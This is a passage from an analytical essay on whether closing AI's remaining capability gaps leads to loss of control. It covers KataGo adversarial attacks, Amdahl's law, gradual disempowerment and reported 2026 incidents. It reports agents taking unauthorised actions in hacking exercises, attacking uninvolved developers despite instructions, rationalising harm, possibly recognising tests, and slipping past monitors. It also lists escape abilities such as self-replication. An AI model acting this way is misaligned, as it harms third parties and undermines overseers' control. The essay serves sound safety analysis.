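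KataGo's developers tried to repair this by having the program practise from positions that contained such rings. Online players found more variants, and the developers added those too. These positions eventually made up a few tenths of a percent of the practice games. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against a retrained version from May 2023.

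Later repairs also had mixed results. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new adversary used the ring trick to win 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo. Another won 91% of games against the strongest version from the end of 2023 by repeatedly getting it to give away two stones. This method worked less well when KataGo searched more positions. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

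An AI can therefore be strong on average at a single task and still be weak in its worst cases. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents is an average over the positions they usually create, but an adversary steers the game towards the positions KataGo plays worst. The repairs helped, since beating the new versions required a new attack. But practice on known failures did not make KataGo reliable on unknown ones, which fits what Tsiokos found with tiny networks.

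These results show that a program can be better than every human player and still lose to a strategy that a human can use. They do not show that people understand Go better than KataGo does, since the researchers needed a computer to find the first attack, and an unaided champion playing normally would still lose.

Such a weakness matters more if somebody is looking for it. If the shop's AI system misreads one unusual kind of invoice, the owner may lose a few pounds a year. But a dishonest supplier who discovers the mistake could send only invoices of that kind. The owner couldn't predict this from the average error rate on ordinary invoices.

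### Why the last tasks may matter most

A few remaining gaps can limit what AI achieves even when nobody exploits them, because a job is finished only when all its parts are. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill a share *p* of a job's working time and does them *s* times as fast as a person. If the remaining tasks take as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

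Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does its share instantly, the second term in the denominator disappears and the factor becomes 1 / (1 − *p*). With 95% of the working time automated, the job gets done at most 20 times faster, however capable the AI system is. If AI is only ten times as fast as a person, the job gets done about 6.9 times faster.

If a bookkeeper works 40 hours a week, two of them on the phone to suppliers about doubtful invoices, and AI does everything else instantly, a week's work takes two hours. Automating one of those two hours would hardly change a list of the tasks AI can do, but it would double the bookkeeper's speed again, just as automating the first 20 hours did.

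The same reasoning applies to any gap that stays open while others close. AI that designs a kitchen in seconds does not shorten the days a fitter spends installing the kitchen. A company whose models write research code instantly still has to wait for the experiments to run, and if the models choose experiments poorly, it may spend some of that time on experiments that weren't worth running.

AI can also add human work. If the shop owner spends four hours a week checking the AI system's books, the week's work takes six hours instead of two, and the job goes only 6.7 times faster. This is one reason knowing when the system is wrong could help a user more than another small gain in accuracy.

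The calculation assumes that people keep doing the job the same way, but they may reorganise the work around the missing tasks. The shop could require electronic invoices with every field filled in, so that it seldom had to phone suppliers. If the calls fell from two hours a week to half an hour, the maximum speed-up would rise from 20 times to 80, even though AI had become no better at making them. Similarly, warehouses can arrange their shelves to suit robots that could not cope with an ordinary home.

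If each shop needs two hours of calls a week, one bookkeeper could also handle the calls for 20 shops in a 40-hour week. The limit still holds, but a task that AI cannot do might then protect only one job in 20.

Mathematicians reorganised their work in this way when they accepted the Riemann proof. Experts normally have to read and understand a proof before they accept it, but this one was 17 million lines long, so that would have been hopeless. Volunteers instead checked that the theorem was the right one and left the rest to programs, and they finished in about a day. People no longer had to do the slowest task, reading and understanding the proof, to establish that the hypothesis was true.

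It was still needed to understand why. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years, and many mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for its ideas. People can easily remove a task that is only a means to something else, as with the calls about invoices, but removing a task that is part of what they want changes the result. For example, if a shop stopped answering angry customers, the job would go faster, but the customers would still be angry.

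## Whether closing the gaps would mean losing control

The second inference from the shrinking list is that people will lose control of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This is a strict definition. If the shop's AI system pays the wrong supplier, nobody has lost control in this sense, because the owner can phone the bank and switch the system off.

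Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Some think this could lead to human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it will notice dangerous behaviour in time.

An empty list would not amount to loss of control, so anyone who expects one to lead to the other has to fill in the steps between them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions. AI systems must have the abilities, they must have a tendency to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage. With safeguards as a separate step, the argument is:

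1. AI systems can do nearly every task that people can.
2. They therefore have the abilities they would need to escape people's control.
3. At least one system tends to use those abilities against people's wishes.
4. That system has access to the computers, money or equipment it needs.
5. Safeguards fail to detect or stop it in time.
6. People therefore lose control and cannot get it back at a bearable cost.

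### Which steps the shrinking list affects

The shrinking list of unsolved tasks supports the first step directly and the second only in part. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could help an AI system escape control: acting on its own over long periods, deceiving people, working out what they believe and want, understanding its own situation (including whether somebody is testing it), evading monitoring, persuading people, and keeping copies of itself running. Few of these appear on lists of unsolved tasks. Marcus's tasks include writing persuasive legal briefs, but not deceiving an overseer or surviving an attempt to shut the system down.

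Matching the abilities of an individual person would not put an AI system beyond human control either. Burglars have the abilities of adult humans, and the police still catch some of them. To escape control, an AI system would have to outdo people who work together and have AI systems of their own. But unlike a burglar, an AI system with enough computers could make ten thousand copies of itself overnight.

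The list hardly bears on the third step, because a system can be capable of something without tending to do it. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It could still find its way around, but it had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people intend.

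Ability may still affect tendency indirectly. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to discover bad behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. A system could also cause trouble without being misaligned, since somebody could instruct it to escape control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could deliberately release highly independent AI systems.

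People decide how much access AI systems get, at least at first. The shop owner could let an AI system prepare payments but keep the right to approve them. As the system gets better at bookkeeping, approving every payment will start to look like a waste of time. Competition could push much larger organisations to drop similar checks, so AI systems will probably get more access as they become able to do more tasks.

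Better AI could weaken safeguards or strengthen them. Companies typically have one AI model check another's actions and reasoning, and a more capable model can be both a better monitor and harder to monitor. On balance, monitoring currently seems to be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

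A rough calculation shows how the steps combine. The probability of losing control in this way is

P(abilities) × P(tendency) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail),

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose the four factors are 50%, 10%, 50% and 20% (invented figures), which gives 0.5%. If AI cleared the list and the first factor rose to 100%, the result would only double, to 1%. But if people also gave such capable systems all the access they needed, and safeguards failed twice as often against them, the result would be 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.4 = 4%. Most of the increase would then come from the access and the safeguards.

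### Ability and power

Someone can accept that AI will do nearly every task and still deny that people will lose control of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform a society and remain tools, whereas many people, hopeful or fearful, see AI as something like a separate species.

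Power depends on money, legal rights and other people's cooperation, and skill does not automatically bring any of these. Even the best bookkeeper cannot withdraw money from the shop's account without the authority to sign. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people's power over their surroundings comes from technology rather than better brains, and AI will be part of that technology.

They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to try a system in less important settings first. A system that carried out its instructions in absurd or destructive ways would probably fail there, long before anyone let it run a power grid. People would not have to make AI perfectly obedient either, because they could limit its permissions, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other machines.

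This view can hold even if AI progresses quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They reject the idea that a superintelligent system would remove such obstacles by itself, which they say is held by both heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics.

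An AI system that tried to take over an economy would face many of the same obstacles. It might design a factory in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to grant the permits, pour the concrete and connect the electricity.

Kapoor and colleagues still want a broad range of defences. Alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) is only one of these, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. They also want to reform institutions so that people get the benefits of AI sooner, for instance through faster drug testing. These aims can conflict, because slow procedures delay harm as well as benefits. A company that removes human approvals to work faster also loses a safeguard, unless it replaces them with something equally good.

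K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, questioned whether broad ability has to belong to a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service might translate documents, another might design bridges, and others would develop new services as needed. Together they could do all the remaining tasks, including AI research, without any of them having a lasting goal of its own.

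Companies have since built general-purpose models that can each prove theorems, write programs and operate a desktop computer, so the technology now looks less like Drexler's collection of services. But customers usually give a copy of a model one assignment, with certain permissions, and stop it when the work is done. A model used this way is still much closer to a service than to an agent pursuing its own goals, but the arrangement protects people only if the model keeps to its assignment.

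### A few abilities may be enough

AI would not have to surpass people at every task, or even nearly every task, for them to lose control of it. An AI system that could hack into computers, persuade people to help it and follow a plan for months might escape control even if it could not fold a shirt or write a decent novel. One of these skills, hacking, is closely related to programming, in which AI has advanced especially fast.

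Hacking and persuasion also turn capability into power. A bookkeeper needs the authority to sign, but a hacker can take permissions nobody granted, and a persuasive system can talk someone into granting them. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power therefore holds much better for a system that proves theorems than for one that breaks into banks.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that a system would still have to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, and that AI could not yet do so. The chances multiply, as they do in a freelance project where every part has to be good. A system with a 60% chance of managing each of seven steps would manage all of them only about 2.8% of the time (0.6⁷). One ability in which AI is very weak could stop the whole plan.

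But the system might be able to try again. With a 2.8% chance each time, 100 independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since AI agents that fail at a task tend to fail at it again. People would probably also notice some of the failures and respond, so much depends on how quickly they notice.

Part of the February assessment is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but lost track of longer ones. METR's time horizons show that agents have since improved at long tasks, although projects lasting weeks may still be a weak point.

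AI's weakness at physical work also limits it because AI systems need chips and electricity, and people build the factories, repair the power lines and replace the broken machines. A system that drove these people away would soon stop running. But a system could instead pay or deceive them, and the electrician who maintains a data centre may not know what its computers are doing. The gap in physical work is therefore some protection against a system that would harm everyone, but much less against one that people keep running without realising what it is doing.

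### Losing control without a hostile system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system hacks anything or has hostile aims. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI took over most of this work. Some governments with large oil revenues already depend little on their citizens' taxes, and they often respond less to what their citizens want.

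Nobody has to intend this outcome, since each step towards it might seem sensible to whoever takes it. A company that leaves decisions to slow human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster, and states compete in a similar way. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, the owners of AI systems could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to replace more people.

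Bengio and colleagues call a similar process passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens. They distinguish this from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient.

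Suppose the shop owner has an AI system keep the books for ten years. By then, nobody in the shop remembers how to keep accounts, and the bank, the suppliers and the tax office deal only with AI systems. The owner still has the right to switch the system off, but that right would give the owner very little control if using it could mean closing the shop.

The shrinking list matters more to this argument than to the one about hacking. A few abilities might let an AI system escape, but people lose their importance to the economy and the state only if AI can do most of their work more cheaply. Employment figures show little sign of this so far. Bengio and colleagues cite research from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career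 workers in the most exposed occupations.

The weakest step in the argument is from people being unnecessary to people being powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have legal protection. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its workers and officials, and that no country has yet been able to do without nearly all of them. But Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where a country's money comes from if they are in place beforehand. That is a reason to reform institutions early, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

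### What the 2026 incidents show about tendencies

In 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents went beyond what people had asked them to do. The best known is an OpenAI agent's attack on a system belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Gibson notes in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

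In July, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a defined target. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

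*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a fluke by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. It recorded how often each model tried to attack an outsider, and the reasons it gave in its private reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking in the other runs |
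|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

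Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 got the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. If GPT-5.5 became better at hacking but was otherwise unchanged, it might start to attack. Closing a gap in ability could therefore reveal a tendency that such a model already had.

The results also show that a model's abilities do not determine how it tends to behave. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much the newer models' behaviour had improved and how much they had become better at recognising a test.

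GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret because, in 89% of runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently in a real exercise, although the attacks violated its instructions either way.

Knowing that an act was harmful did not reliably stop the models. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked separately, Mythos 5 usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. An ethics exam could therefore be very misleading about how a model will act when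 it is busy with a difficult task.

Other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt someone, though the size of this discrepancy depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Mythos 5 stood out for how many bad reasons it gave for believing that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported this conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

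If they are right, the model was not trying to gain power or escape. That is reassuring about its aims but less reassuring about Drexler's services, because a system given a limited task can still use methods nobody authorised. Mythos 5 seems to have pursued the right goal with too little regard for anything else, unlike the coin-collecting agent, which pursued the wrong goal.

None of this was loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The testers could still end the runs, and they changed their procedures afterwards. The circumstances were also unusual, because UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off, and hacking was the assigned work. The study provides no evidence of how often models would go too far when doing bookkeeping.

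Serious cases appear to be rare in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and nothing else as severe. But four in 481 million understates the chance of such an incident, because a model without internet access could not have caused one, and a first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

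The incidents are more worrying as evidence about safeguards, because a company cannot respond to a failed attempt that it has not noticed. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues add that a monitor Anthropic used to review transcripts would probably have missed one of the Claude incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

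### Which entries would be most informative

We would learn little about the risk of losing control if AI wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel or proved another famous conjecture, and much more from testing whether it can replicate itself or resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking these and other abilities that would come before loss of control, and studying separately how often and why systems use them.

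| Entry | Why it would matter | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a goal for weeks and recover from setbacks | Most deliberate escapes would require it | Good for tasks of up to a day or two, unclear beyond that |
| Obtain computers and keep copies of itself running | People could not stop it by switching off one machine | In February, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |
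| Get past a capable monitor that is looking for misconduct | People would not know that they had to act | Monitoring is becoming harder |
| Persuade well-informed people to give it access | It could gain power without breaking in | AI-written content has matched human-written content in some experiments on influence |
| Carry out open-ended AI research without people | It could develop the abilities it lacked | Expert reviewers rejected papers by leading agents |
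| Maintain its own power supply and make its own chips | It would no longer depend on people | Robots compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks |

For gradual disempowerment, the most informative gap to close would be a broad one, such as AI doing most paid work and government administration more cheaply than people. A single impressive demonstration would be weak evidence of disempowerment. Wages, employment and the share of decisions that people still make would be better evidence.

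Closing some of the gaps would make it easier for people to stay in control, for example if AI could reliably recognise misconduct by another AI system or know when it was wrong itself.

Tendencies are harder to track than abilities. One success is enough to show that a system can do something, but no number of well-behaved runs can prove that it will never misbehave. If it behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, so its rate in such exercises could be up to about 1%. The rate could be higher in real use, because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios and the model may have recognised them as tests. If people put the model in a million similar situations, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 attempted attacks.
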